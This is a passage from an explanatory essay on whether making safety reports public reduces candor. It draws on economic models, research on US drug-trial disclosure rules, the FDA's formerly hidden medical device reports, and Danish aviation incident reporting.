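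Speakers are sometimes more honest in public than in private. Suppose a company wants its lenders to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor. Neither can believe what the company tells it privately, but both may be able to believe a statement made to them together. Safety evidence rarely creates this conflict, since a company usually wants everyone to think its product is safe. Farrell and Gibbons also show that a speaker may prefer to reveal nothing. In their example, a manager with two candidates for one promotion keeps both from leaving by giving no hint of who will get it. A company might likewise avoid saying which of two factories has the worse hazard, in the hope that neither workforce will object.

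*Lobbying with two audiences* (Koessler, 2008) finds that the result changes when the speaker can prove its statements. Publicity can then no longer create honesty where the speaker would have been honest with neither audience in private, but it can destroy honesty where the speaker would have been honest with both. Koessler adds that in the latter case the speaker is always better off communicating in public, where it need not reveal everything. Yet some trade associations fight publication, which suggests that they either face different incentives or fear something outside the model, such as lawsuits.

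### When openness deters the test

In *Trials, tricks and transparency* (2008; journal version 2009), Dahm, González and Porteiro model a drug company's incentive to stay ignorant. They find that a compulsory register of all trials, together with a voluntary database of results, can reveal both the existence and the results of every trial. Voluntary disclosure works through unraveling: once everyone knows that a trial took place, silence about its result suggests that the result was bad. But full transparency reduces what a company gains from running a trial, so it runs fewer. They therefore prefer, in principle, a voluntary database without the compulsory register. They give the register qualified support where doctors and other decision-makers can't correctly anticipate which trials companies will run.

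Another constructed example shows how the deterrent works. A drug already on sale earns its maker 60. A further trial would cost 5 and has an even chance of a good result, which would raise earnings to 100, or a bad one, which would end sales if it became known. If the company may withhold a bad result and buyers suspect nothing, the trial is worth half of 100 plus half of 60, minus 5, which is 75, so the company runs it. If it must publish either result, the trial is worth only 45, so the company skips it and keeps its 60. If the company may withhold a bad result but suspicious buyers value a silent company at only 50, it still runs the trial, which is worth 70 compared with 50 for not running it.

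Buyers lose information in both cases. When the company can hide bad results, buyers still learn about the good ones and can infer something from silence. When it must publish, buyers can trust the results of any trial it runs, but it never runs this one. A publication requirement deters trials most when a product already sells well without further evidence, because a bad result could reduce sales more than a good one could increase them. It doesn't deter a trial that the law requires before the product can be sold, if the company still wants to sell it.

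Dahm and colleagues (2018) find that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also weakens the incentive to test. Their example has two buyers, one more cautious than the other, and measures welfare as profits plus the benefits to buyers, minus side effects and the cost of inspections. With no enforcement, welfare is 480. If the agency detects problems 34 percent of the time and the fine is 990, the company tests and reports honestly, and welfare rises to 505. If the agency detects problems 63 percent of the time and the fine is 300, welfare falls to 451, because both buyers trust the agency enough to buy unless it finds a problem, which leaves the company no reason to test. They chose these numbers to show that the result is possible, not that it is common, and they say that enforcement often improved welfare in the examples they explored.

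A company may avoid testing even if only its regulator would see the results. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) studies banks that can build several risk models and choose which ones to show their regulator. The banks produce less information when the regulator monitors them to find the models they withheld. A study that finds less testing after a disclosure law would therefore have to separate the effect of publication from the effect of the duty to submit.

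### Predictions that evidence could contradict

| Model | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescott | After publication begins, troubled companies report less bad news and the regulator spends more on its own inspections; healthy companies change little | Troubled companies report as much as before, with the same penalties and inspections |
| Unraveling | Where outsiders know that a report exists and companies may release it, all but the worst do so | Many companies with good reports stay silent |
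| Berlin | Under secrecy, regulators go easier on companies that confess; under publication, they examine more and demand more precautions of everyone | Companies confess in secret although regulators never show leniency and can impose only mild penalties |
| Worked example | Publication reduces reporting where outsiders can't check, and can increase it where they can | Reporting changes equally for facts that are easy and hard to check |
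| Farrell and Gibbons | Companies that fear the public more than they value the regulator's help give frank opinions only in private | Confidential opinions are as vague as public ones |
| Dahm and colleagues | Companies run fewer optional tests, especially of products that already sell well, and publish more of the results | Optional testing holds steady after publication becomes compulsory |

Some of these predictions are easier to test than others. Researchers can count registered drug trials before and after a disclosure law, but they can seldom see what a bank told its examiner. Berlin's best-known result is even harder to test, because it concerns which policy a regulator ought to choose. If a regulator with a poor model keeps its examinations secret, that doesn't disprove the result, because the regulator may have chosen badly.

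An average across all companies can also hide a loss of candor. In Prescott's model, healthy companies keep reporting as before, so if 95 of 100 companies are healthy, a study of all 100 might find almost no change even if the other five had stopped reporting bad news altogether.

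## What happened when drug trial results had to be made public?

Drug trials are a good test of some of these predictions. Since 2007, US law has required companies to post the results of many trials on a public website, and a rule that took effect in 2017 extended this requirement to trials of drugs that never reach the market. Economists have compared what companies did before and after each change.

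Publishing trial results could leave readers with less evidence in several ways, not all of which involve candor. Companies might run fewer trials, describe the results more favorably in public, or give the regulator less information than they would in confidence. The American studies contain considerable evidence on the number and speed of trials, some on wording, and almost none on what companies give the regulator.

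### From a list of trials to a list of results

New drugs normally go through three phases of testing in people. Phase 1 tests safety in a few dozen volunteers, Phase 2 tests up to several hundred patients for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests as many as 3,000 to confirm that it does. A 1997 law required the sponsors of some trials for serious diseases to register them, and the website ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public in 2000, listing trials but not their results. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing papers on trials not registered at the outset, and registrations rose by 73 percent.

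The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 added trial results to what sponsors must disclose publicly. According to *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the sponsor of a covered trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post a summary of the results, including harm to patients, within a year of finishing. Phase 1 trials are exempt. A sponsor that breaks the rules can lose federal research grants and be fined $10,000 a day.

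*Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, describes a large gap in the act. It did not require results for drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never approved. Drugs that fail their trials seldom win approval, so the results of many failed trials stayed unavailable. The 2017 Final Rule closed this gap for trials that finished collecting their main data on or after January 18, 2017. It also requires companies to state exactly how and when they measured each outcome, report deaths in detail, and post the full trial protocol and statistical analysis plan.

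For years almost nobody enforced the disclosure rules. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, notes that the FDA sent its first notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than thirteen years after the act. UCLA Anderson Review cites a 2020 analysis of about 4,700 trials completed in 2018 and 2019, which found that sponsors filed on time for fewer than half of the trials and filed nothing for nearly a third. Most of the research therefore concerns a duty that companies could ignore at little risk. It is a poor guide to the effects of a well-enforced law, but it does show which results companies would rather not post.

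### Bad news reached the public more often

Cunningham and colleagues studied Phase 2 trials that companies ran at least partly in the United States, using a commercial database that records when each trial's results became public. Of the trials completed from 2010 to 2016, 68 percent had public results within two years, compared with 78 percent of those completed from 2017 to 2019. Most of the increase came from trials that had failed, proved inconclusive or stopped early. Their rate rose from 60 to 75 percent, while the rate for successful trials rose from 85 to 92 percent.

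Suppose companies complete 1,000 trials, of which 300 succeed and 700 fail. At the old rates, the public would see 255 successes and 420 failures, so failures would make up 62 percent of the public record instead of the true 70 percent. At the new rates, the public would see 276 successes and 525 failures, which would raise the share of failures to 66 percent. The record would still understate the share of trials that failed, but by about half as much.

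The deadline seems to account for most of the change. During the first year after completion, companies released results at much the same pace before and after the rule. A difference appeared only at the one-year mark, when companies posted many unsuccessful results at once. The effect was even stronger among universities and other non-commercial sponsors, whose rate of reporting within two years rose from about 20 percent to about 60 percent. This is good evidence that a clearer legal duty leads sponsors to disclose more unfavorable results, but weaker evidence for the discipline claim, since a company can post a failed trial on time and still describe it badly.

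Companies also withhold results because of competition. Kao's example is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew after some 80 million patients had taken it. Merck had known for years of trial findings that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks. Kao says the company withheld them because it feared an unfavorable comparison with Pfizer's competing drug, Celebrex.

To find out how common such behavior was, Kao looked at Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials that began in 2007 or later and ended by 2019. Counting each trial once for every disease it concerned gave 147,413 observations, and Kao then concentrated on trials with private sponsors. The test relied on nobody being able to predict exactly when the FDA will approve a promising drug. The agency's fast-track reviews took 226 days on average, with a standard deviation of 74. Kao compared trials that started after a rival's drug for the same disease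 had won fast-track approval with trials in diseases where no rival's drug had yet won it. After a rival's approval, the chance that a company would post its results within two years fell by 5.3 percentage points from a base of 41 percent. The journal version, *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (2025), also gives this as a relative drop of 13 percent.

Companies withheld good results as well as bad ones. The drop in disclosure was about the same for projects that moved on to the next phase and for projects that were discontinued. A wish to keep useful knowledge from competitors can explain why a company would hide a success, while embarrassment can't. Kao also found that companies timed their disclosures to protect later patents, because an early posting can give a rival grounds for arguing that the invention was no longer new. After a rival's drug was approved, companies became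 1.6 percent less likely to randomize their trials, so the underlying evidence may have got a little worse too.

Kao's finding supports one part of the claim that disclosure chills candor, which is that public release gives companies a reason to withhold even good results. But every trial in the sample was subject to posting on the same public website, so Kao compared different levels of competition and did not compare public reporting with confidential reporting. Withholding results was also legal in some cases, because before 2017 the act exempted drugs without FDA approval. This is one reason Kao describes the disclosures as voluntary.

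HEC Paris' *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation* (2025) summarizes similar findings by Capkun and Wang. They found that 83 percent of trials missed the one-year deadline, and that stiffer competition lowered disclosure unless the company led its field. Companies were also less likely to disclose when their peers had already shared data on similar conditions. The peers' openness apparently didn't shame other companies into disclosing, contrary to what the discipline claim would suggest.

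### Edited objectives and flattering papers

Drug companies that must publish trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov still choose when to post them, whether to change the trial's stated objectives, and which scientific papers to link to the results. *Timing, modifications, and tenor of firms' mandatory R&D disclosures* (Rathee, Malik and Salandra, 2025) examines these three choices.

Companies with more competitors posted results sooner, by 47 days for a one-standard-deviation rise in competition, according to Clinical Insider's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025). The same companies made heavier changes to their objectives, even after the trial was over and the results were in, and linked to papers with a more positive tone. Some added new main outcomes, and others changed when or how they measured an outcome.

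Suppose a company tests whether a drug prevents heart attacks within a year. It doesn't, but patients' blood pressure is lower after six months. If the company edits the trial's registry record so that blood pressure at six months becomes the main objective, a failed trial looks like a successful one. Medical researchers call this outcome switching. University of Bath's *Navigating competition in pharmaceutical R&D disclosures* acknowledges that some edits are warranted. A company may be correcting a mistake or adding detail that the registry's staff had asked for. Someone would have to read each edit to tell which kind it is.

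The finding on speed seems to contradict Kao, who found that companies facing more competition took longer to post. *Does Competition Affect the Likelihood, Speed and Tenor of Mandatory R&D Disclosures?* (2021), an earlier version by the same team, suggests how both could be right. It covered 7,731 completed trials that fell under the act between 2008 and 2019, whereas Kao's sample included many trials that did not. It found that companies under intense competition were less likely to post, but quicker when they did. If the companies with the most to hide post nothing, the rest will look prompt on average. The speed of posting is therefore an unreliable measure of candor unless one also knows which companies posted nothing.

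Of the findings in this research, the edits come closest to the behavior that the chill claim predicts, which is submitting on time but adjusting the content for outside readers. They don't show that the regulator was misled. A company must give the FDA its trial plans before it tests a new drug in people, so the agency already has the original objectives for those trials. The public can also trace the changes because the registry keeps earlier versions of each record, which outsiders couldn't do with a confidential file.

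Publishing a trial's objectives in advance may lead researchers to report its results more honestly. The best-known evidence is a 2015 study by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin of large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, reported that year in Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Clinical Trial Reporting Requirements Could Inhibit Data Access*. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 57 percent found a significant benefit, compared with 8 percent of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. If researchers had previously searched their data for an outcome that came out well, registration would have stopped them, and the drop in positive findings would reflect more accurate reporting.

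But the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government agency, had funded all of these trials. The researchers had no product to protect from competitors, so their behavior may be a poor guide to how companies behave. The trials also show what happened after researchers began registering their plans, which was well before they had to post results. With only 55 trials, other changes could have affected the results a lot. For instance, heart patients were getting better routine care by 2000, which would make it harder for a new drug to show an added benefit.

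In *Phacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani examined the statistical results that sponsors of commercial trials had reported to the registry. When researchers manipulate their data to reach statistical significance, results tend to cluster just past the usual threshold. Adda and colleagues found no such cluster overall, although the number of Phase 3 results from smaller companies did jump suspiciously at the threshold. This is mildly reassuring about the numbers that companies post, but it doesn't cover the trials they leave out.

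### Fewer trials, and slower ones

The most-studied effect of the mandate is on how much research companies do. Hsu and colleagues followed 6,537 new-drug projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012. On average, companies suspended 11 percent of projects a year. Adjusting for differences between projects and companies, the yearly chance of suspension rose by 4.7 percentage points after the 2007 act. However, this before-and-after comparison does not separate the act's effect from that of the 2008 financial crisis.

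They therefore also compared diseases. Companies sponsor nearly all the research on some diseases, while universities do much of it on others. Because university researchers want to publish in journals, the journals' registration policy had already pushed them to reveal more. Hsu and colleagues expected the act to release the most new information where companies dominated. In those diseases, suspensions did rise more and new projects fell more. A one-standard-deviation increase in the companies' share went with a 4.9 percent rise in suspensions, or about half a percentage point, and a 6.5 percent fall in new projects.

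Hsu and colleagues think companies were learning from each other's failures. Before the act, when rivals abandoned projects for a disease, a company became less likely to abandon its own, presumably because it faced less competition. After the act, it became more likely to. Most of the companies that reacted had weaker records, and they reacted mainly to failures at stronger rivals. If that's right, publication did what its supporters wanted, because a company that reads about a rival's failure and drops a similar drug saves money and spares patients a pointless trial.

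Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the details. First, the 2007 act did not cover drugs that never won approval, so it exempted many of the failures from which companies were supposedly learning. Second, non-commercial sponsors were slow to release results. Even from 2010 to 2016, only about a fifth of their Phase 2 trials had public results within two years. If universities were revealing so little, diseases with many university trials are a doubtful comparison group. Measurement is another problem, because the database that Hsu and colleagues used draws partly on ClinicalTrials.gov, so the act may have made suspensions easier to see. Hsu and colleagues tried to address this by treating a project as suspended if it went years without news. Better records are less likely to explain the fall in new projects, since they should have made new projects more visible too.

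Drug trials slowed after the 2017 rule took effect. Cunningham and colleagues found that the median length of a Phase 2 trial rose from about 700 days to about 900. The share of Phase 1 trials that companies followed with another trial of the same drug within a year fell from almost 70 percent to less than half. In a smaller set of 1,294 cancer trials, the number of hospitals or clinics still active two years into a trial fell from about eight to fewer than four.

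Their explanation is that companies were waiting for each other's results. If a rival is testing a drug that works in a similar way, and the law will soon force it to publish, a company can save money by holding off until the results appear. To check this, they counted the related trials that had finished but not yet reported. After the rule took effect, but not before, companies completed their own cancer trials more slowly and used fewer sites when there were more of these unreported trials. Non-commercial sponsors also began posting results faster, but their trials slowed little or not at all. This fits the explanation, because a university that isn't competing for a market has less reason to wait.

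This evidence is still mostly a comparison of two periods. A small slowdown had already begun among trials that started in 2015 and 2016, after regulators announced the rule but before it applied. Companies may have been preparing for it, or something else may have been slowing trials down. The rule may also have encouraged delay, which would count against disclosure. The one-year clock starts when a trial ends, so a company that wants to keep its results from rivals can gain time by letting the trial run on. Cunningham and colleagues found no sign that companies were merely misreporting end dates, because the gap between Phase 2 and Phase 3 did not shrink, but that doesn't rule out real delays to keep results secret.

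Wang (2024) reports a pattern closer to deterrence. After disclosure of failures became mandatory, sponsors with more private knowledge to lose were less inclined to start new trials. Sponsors learned most in medical areas where they had little expertise of their own. The pattern only partly resembles the theory of Dahm and colleagues, in which a company avoids a trial because it fears bad news about its own product. Hsu, Cunningham and Wang instead found companies reacting to what rivals might reveal or learn. None of them separately examined optional trials of drugs that were already selling well, where the theory predicts the largest drop.

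None of this shows a loss of candor, because a company that drops a trial hasn't concealed anything, even if a regulator might have liked to see the outcome. But a researcher who only counted the results submitted each year could easily mistake the slowdown for reluctance to disclose.

### Were the drugs any safer?

If publication weeds out bad projects, the remaining drugs should do less harm. Hsu and colleagues counted the serious adverse events, such as deaths, disabilities and hospital stays, reported to the FDA for approved drugs from 2004 to 2017. Drugs whose development began after the 2007 act had about 89 fewer such reports a year, or 49 percent less than the average of 182.

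Bourveau, Capkun and Wang (2020), in *Consequences of Disclosing Clinical Trial Results*, seem to have found the opposite. After the act passed, the companies it affected had more reports of adverse events and faulty products, and they recalled more drugs and medical devices. The increase was larger at companies whose shares' bid-ask spread fell more. This spread, the gap between buying and selling prices, tends to narrow when investors feel better informed.

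The two results can both hold because the studies measured different things. Hsu and colleagues compared newer drugs with older ones, while Bourveau and colleagues counted complaints against whole companies, whose older products were still on sale. A doctor who reads in a newly posted trial that a drug can damage the liver may recognize the next case and report it. Reports about an old drug would then rise even though it was doing no more harm than before. In a talk on an earlier version of the paper, *The Real Effects of Clinical Trial Disclosures*, Capkun similarly interpreted the recalls as a sign of closer scrutiny by academics and practitioners.

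Neither count is clear evidence of how candid companies were. Doctors, pharmacists and patients file many of the reports, so a rise need not mean that companies became franker. A fall could mean that fewer people took the drugs, since Hsu and colleagues describe controls for a drug's age but not for the number of people who take it. Their newer group also included only drugs that went from first trial to approval within about ten years, which may have favored drugs with few problems.

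Hsu and colleagues also estimated that slower research may have lost 7.6 million years of healthy life, while safer drugs may have added 10.2 million. Both estimates use data on twenty diseases from only two years, 2000 and 2016. They declined to say whether the act had done more good than harm. They also considered whether the act had worked by discouraging fraud. Suspensions rose even among companies they judged less likely to cheat, but they could not rule out some disciplining effect.

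### What the regulator receives

A posting on ClinicalTrials.gov is a summary for the public. A company that wants approval for a drug must separately give the FDA all the relevant trial data. The FDA publishes summaries of its own reviews when it approves a drug, but the 2007 act did not require companies to publish anything about drugs that weren't approved. The American mandate thus changed what the public could see but not what companies had to give the FDA. None of the studies compares companies' confidential files with their public postings, or the files from before the mandate with those from after it.

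The mandate may have given the FDA more information in one respect. Drug makers often run further trials after a drug is on the market, to persuade doctors or to explore new uses, and Kao notes that in most cases they need not send those findings to the FDA. The public posting could be the only account of such trials the agency gets.

Europe provides a more direct test, because its regulator publishes the company's own submission. That submission includes clinical study reports, which are full accounts of trials and can run to thousands of pages. For decades companies wrote these reports only for officials. In 2014 the European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, adopted a policy of publishing the reports in new applications for approval, starting with those filed in 2015. Companies may propose redactions to protect patients' identities and commercial secrets, and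 the agency decides whether to accept the commercial ones.

Professional medical writers draft many of these reports, and in 2016 a group from their European and American associations responded with a free guide, *CORE Reference*. It goes through the 1995 international guideline on clinical study reports and adds advice on writing reports that will be published. It distinguishes the report sent to the regulator from the redacted version released to the public, and encourages writers to draft the original so that little of it will need redacting.

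This advice matters for candor because the regulator may never see a passage that a writer leaves out of the draft to avoid having it blacked out later. The regulator would still have the original if the company only blacked out the passage before release.

The type of edit determines whether anything important is lost. Suppose a draft states that a 61-year-old woman at a clinic in Ghent went into hospital with liver failure on March 3, nineteen days after her first dose. A careful writer could remove the clinic and the date but keep the rest. Her neighbors would find it harder to recognize her, and the regulator would still know how soon the drug might have harmed her. A writer could also reduce the sentence to "one patient had a liver-related event". That protects her privacy slightly better but removes most of what a safety reviewer needs. Either edit would be accepted as a privacy measure.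 The writer could instead move her details to the individual patient listings at the back of the report, which the European agency does not routinely publish. The regulator would still have the details, though less conveniently, but the public usually would not see them.

*CORE Reference* was meant to make clinical study reports clearer and easier to publish, and nothing in that purpose required writers to include less about safety findings. But the manual shows only what writers were told to do. No published study appears to have compared reports written before the European policy with those written after it to see whether descriptions of harm became shorter or vaguer. Without such a study, nobody can say whether the rewriting mainly protected patients or also deprived regulators of information they needed.

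There are two reasons to expect the damage to be small. Unlike DuPont with its blood tests, a company applying for approval wants a favorable decision from the regulator, and a vague report is likely to prompt questions and delay. The listings also let officials check the text. A reviewer can see, for example, that "a liver-related event" in the text is recorded in the listing as a death from liver failure. The risk is greater for judgments that appear only in the text, such as an investigator's opinion that the drug probably caused the death.

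A researcher with access to a regulator's archive could use the same listings to compare reports by the same company on similar drugs from before and after 2015, measuring how much of the information about each serious event also appeared in the text. Finding an unaffected control group would be harder, because companies commonly use one report for regulators around the world, so a change made for European readers may also appear in reports to American regulators. The agency stopped publishing most reports in 2018, as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam after Brexit, and began again in 2023. That pause is of limited help, because companies knew the policy still stood, and many would have written their reports expecting the public to read them eventually.

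## Do confidential reports of accidents and injuries contain more or better evidence?

The drug studies lack a comparison between what companies tell the public and what they tell a regulator in confidence, but medical device reports allow a rough one. For about twenty years, American device makers reported injuries and malfunctions to the FDA through two channels. The public could read only the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The other channel, the alternative summary reporting program, let selected companies send spreadsheets instead of individual reports.

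### A report and a line in a spreadsheet

A device maker normally files a separate report each time it learns that its product may have killed or seriously injured someone, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. FDA's *MDR Data Files* shows that these reports combine standard codes with free text and that the public has been able to read them in the MAUDE database since 1999.

To join the summary program, a company wrote to the FDA explaining why a particular kind of device deserved an exemption. Under the rules in FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2000), it then sent one line per event each quarter. The line gave a complaint number, the model, the date the company learned of the event, and whether it was a death, an injury or a malfunction. It also had codes for the fault, the effect on the patient and the result of any evaluation. It had no room for a description, so if a surgical stapler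 jammed, the line would not include details a doctor might want, such as how thick the tissue was or how many times someone had already fired the device. The company still had to investigate each complaint and keep a file on it, but those details usually stayed with the company unless the FDA demanded a full report, which it could do for any event.

The program was for familiar problems. Companies had to report most deaths individually, along with fires, single failures that injured several people, and events they considered unusual. Because of that last category, companies decided for themselves whether a problem was already well known.

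The FDA's reason for the program was efficiency. Larry Kessler, the former FDA official who proposed it, said that about 15 people were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them so similar that the work was "mind-numbing" (KFF Health News, *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*). A spreadsheet would let them look quickly for new problems or sudden increases in old ones. The head of the FDA's device center gave much the same reason when the program ended (Shuren, in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*). Neither argued that companies would be franker in private. The FDA said it didn't publish the spreadsheets because their format didn't fit the public database. Secrecy was a side effect of a plan to save labor, and the program wasn't designed to test whether secrecy improved candor.

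The FDA granted 108 exemptions over the life of the program. In 2017 companies reported more than 480,000 events under these exemptions, about half the number of device records added to MAUDE that year.

### What came out in 2019

Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix when the surgical stapler locked up. He searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, for similar failures and found none. He then surveyed leading surgeons and learned that more than two-thirds had either experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the FDA received nearly 10,000 through its nonpublic summary program. Few outsiders knew the program existed, and even Robert Califf, who ran the FDA until 2017, told KFF Health News that he had not known about it.

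Three months after KFF Health News published these findings in March 2019, the FDA ended the program and posted over six million records. ICIJ's *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports* estimated that this roughly doubled the number of public incident reports. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million separate incidents. Nearly four-fifths involved blood glucose meters or dental implants, and almost half a million involved breast implants. The first release omitted the codes for what happened to each patient, which the FDA added in 2022.

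A database with an undisclosed gap can mislead people more than one that is plainly closed. Matt Baretich, an engineer who advises hospitals on device safety, told KFF Health News that he may have searched for a problem, found nothing and concluded that there wasn't one. A former device-company manager said that sales representatives could print out the public reports and leave out the rest. In the economists' models, readers become suspicious of silence only if they know that a report exists, and hardly anyone knew that these reports existed.

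The records also included 176 deaths. The program allowed companies to report about two-thirds of these, which involved certain heart valves that had been implanted for at least five years. The other 59 did not qualify, and KFF Health News found that companies appeared to have revised only eight of those in later summaries. The FDA replied that it routinely contacted the manufacturer about an ineligible event. It said that some companies had mistakenly labeled an event as a death, that it had required others to file a report in MAUDE, and that ineligible deaths made up 0.001 percent of all reports in the program. Medtronic said the patient in the most recent case, which involved an insulin pump, had died of a stroke and pneumonia.

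The figure of eight may understate how many of these cases the FDA handled, because refiling a death in MAUDE did not necessarily lead to a revised summary. The 59 deaths are also weak evidence that companies hid anything from the FDA, since the companies had reported them in the spreadsheets. They are better evidence that a death could be recorded among millions of coded lines without anyone outside the agency knowing whether an official had noticed it.

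Reports with few details could be of little use even to the officials who received them. Under a separate exemption, makers of pelvic mesh sent the FDA spreadsheets of injuries that patients had alleged in lawsuits. Eight companies reported nearly 12,000 injuries this way in 2017. According to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*, FDA officials later told an advisory panel about 476 adverse events in 2017 involving one type of mesh, but did not mention the 12,000. A spokeswoman said the lawsuit summaries lacked the detail to show whether they were relevant. The FDA ordered that type of mesh off the market with little help from those summaries.

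### Did device makers report less in public?

The number of secret reports is weak evidence that secrecy encouraged reporting. According to Kessler, staplers were an easy choice for the program because they malfunctioned so often, so the exempt devices were bound to produce many reports. Filing a line of codes also takes less work than filing a full account.

Companies that reported stapler failures privately appear to have disclosed more than a hundred times as many as those that reported publicly, but the gap may reflect how companies classified failures rather than a chill on candor. Ethicon, one of the two major stapler makers, said it had not used the exemption, so its stapler reports should have been public. Yet MAUDE received only 84 stapler reports from all sources in 2016. MAUDE lists staples separately from staplers, and companies could have filed many of the same failures under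 staples. Medtronic, the other major maker, filed 1,000 public reports about staples in 2015 while it still had its exemption for staplers.

Medtronic stopped using the exemption in July 2017, and in 2018 it filed 11,000 public reports about staples. If most of these described the kinds of failure that had previously gone into the spreadsheets, the company reported about as many publicly as it had privately. That would be evidence that disclosure didn't greatly reduce the number of reports, though it wouldn't show whether the company described the failures as frankly as before.

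The national totals are even harder to interpret. MAUDE gained 1.05 million device records in 2018, 1.33 million in 2019 and 1.57 million in 2020. The end of the exemptions probably contributed to this rise, but the annual number had already grown fivefold in the ten years before 2018. The FDA warns that changes in a company's procedures or a burst of news coverage can change the counts even if devices fail just as often as before. Nobody appears to have published a study comparing the same companies' reports before and after 2019.

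Such a study might be possible for malfunctions. In 2018 the FDA created a successor program that lets companies summarize certain malfunctions every quarter, but excludes deaths and serious injuries and publishes the summaries in MAUDE. A researcher could compare a company's old secret summaries with its new public ones for the same device. The forms would still differ somewhat, but publicity would be a much larger part of what had changed. Making the summaries public would not restore the missing detail, however. According to MedTech Dive, the advocacy group Public Citizen objected that even the new summaries could let manufacturers obscure important information, "either intentionally or unintentionally".

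### Denmark's pilots and air traffic controllers

The strongest evidence that disclosure chills candor comes from aviation. Danish pilots used to report safety problems voluntarily, with no legal protection against prosecution or the release of their reports to the press. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal what some of the reports contained. Christensen (2007), one of the regulator's directors, recounts in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that operators complained and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. The regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

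Publicity is the obvious explanation for the fall, since the rules on punishment had apparently not changed. But Christensen gave no underlying numbers, and something else may have contributed. News coverage can also alert prosecutors, so pilots may have worried less about embarrassment than about what the authorities would do once a mistake was public.

Controllers also had reason to keep quiet. In 2000 the chairman of their association explained on prime-time television why they didn't report, and a parliamentary committee took up the matter. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes the law that followed in 2001, which made several changes at once. It made reporting compulsory, with a fine for failing to report, exempted the reports from the freedom of information law, and made it an offense for officials to disclose them. It also protected people who reported an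 event within 72 hours from prosecution or discipline over it. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse, and an employer can still retrain a controller or take one off duty for safety reasons.

Pilots and controllers often witness each other's mistakes. Under the law, if a pilot reports a controller's error, the controller avoids punishment only by reporting it too. Anyone tempted to stay silent has to consider that the other person may already have filed a report. In terms of the earlier worked example, the law both lowered the penalty for reporting an error and made an unreported error more likely to be discovered.

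Reports of flight operations rose by more than 75 percent, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), Denmark's paper for an international aviation conference. The Danish regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and an average of about 3,700 a year through early 2007.

The best-known figure comes from air traffic control. According to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group, controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of the new system, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. All the earlier reports therefore seem to have concerned that kind of event, which makes the like-for-like increase about threefold rather than sixty-five-fold. The new system also collected reports of small deviations and technical faults, which controllers had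 seldom reported before.

Much of the increase in flight reports could also have been a recovery from the fall of the late 1990s. If the regulator received 100 reports in 1996 and 50 in 1998, and the number was still 50 just before the reform, a 75 percent rise would bring it to about 88, still below the 1996 level. The published percentages for the fall and the rise may not cover exactly the same reports.

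Some evidence suggests that the reports were useful as well as numerous. They revealed many cases in which an aircraft could have strayed onto a runway, and the regulator traced the problem largely to leisure pilots at a single airport with a complicated layout. After a safety campaign, reported runway incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The overall volume of reports stayed steady, which makes it less likely that the fall came from people growing tired of reporting incursions.

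### Confidentiality and immunity

In 2001, Denmark introduced a duty to report, together with limits on who can read a report (confidentiality) and on what can happen to the person who made it (immunity).

| Period | Public access to reports | Duty to report | Protection from punishment | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1997 release | Apparently none in practice | No | No | Starting level |
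| 1997 to 2001 | Possible under freedom of information law | No | No | Half the 1996 level by 1998 |
| After the 2001 reform | Anonymous summaries only | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Flight reports up more than 75 percent |

The fall after 1997 is therefore better evidence about publicity than the larger, better-known rise after 2001. According to SKYbrary, whose account draws on an article by the head of incident investigation at Denmark's air traffic service, controllers had earlier kept silent mainly because they feared sanctions, especially when they were partly at fault. Secrecy alone might therefore not have persuaded many more of them to report.

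The duty to report can raise the number of reports too. In Belgium, reports by air traffic controllers rose 62 percent between 2015 and 2016, and skeyes' *Safety culture* attributes part of the increase to a European regulation that widened the list of events they had to report. Danish controllers also got electronic forms, briefings from their managers and a new team of investigators who told them what had come of their reports.

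American controllers could already report in confidence when the Air Traffic Safety Action Program began, yet they then filed far more reports. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Partners and Programs*, adds that officials who processed the new program's reports saw significant improvements in candor and detail. That was their impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that controllers had left a lot unsaid even when they could report in confidence.

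Confidentiality also does not always protect people from lawsuits. *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment*, a European guide for air traffic services, treats punishment by an employer or regulator, public access, criminal prosecution and civil litigation as separate concerns. It cites two American air-crash cases in which the parties suing sought information from confidential safety programs. In one case the judge provisionally refused access, and in the other the judge granted it. Similarly, the FDA's summary program kept American device makers' reports out of MAUDE, but its rules included no promise of immunity.

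### A pilot's mistake and a company's product

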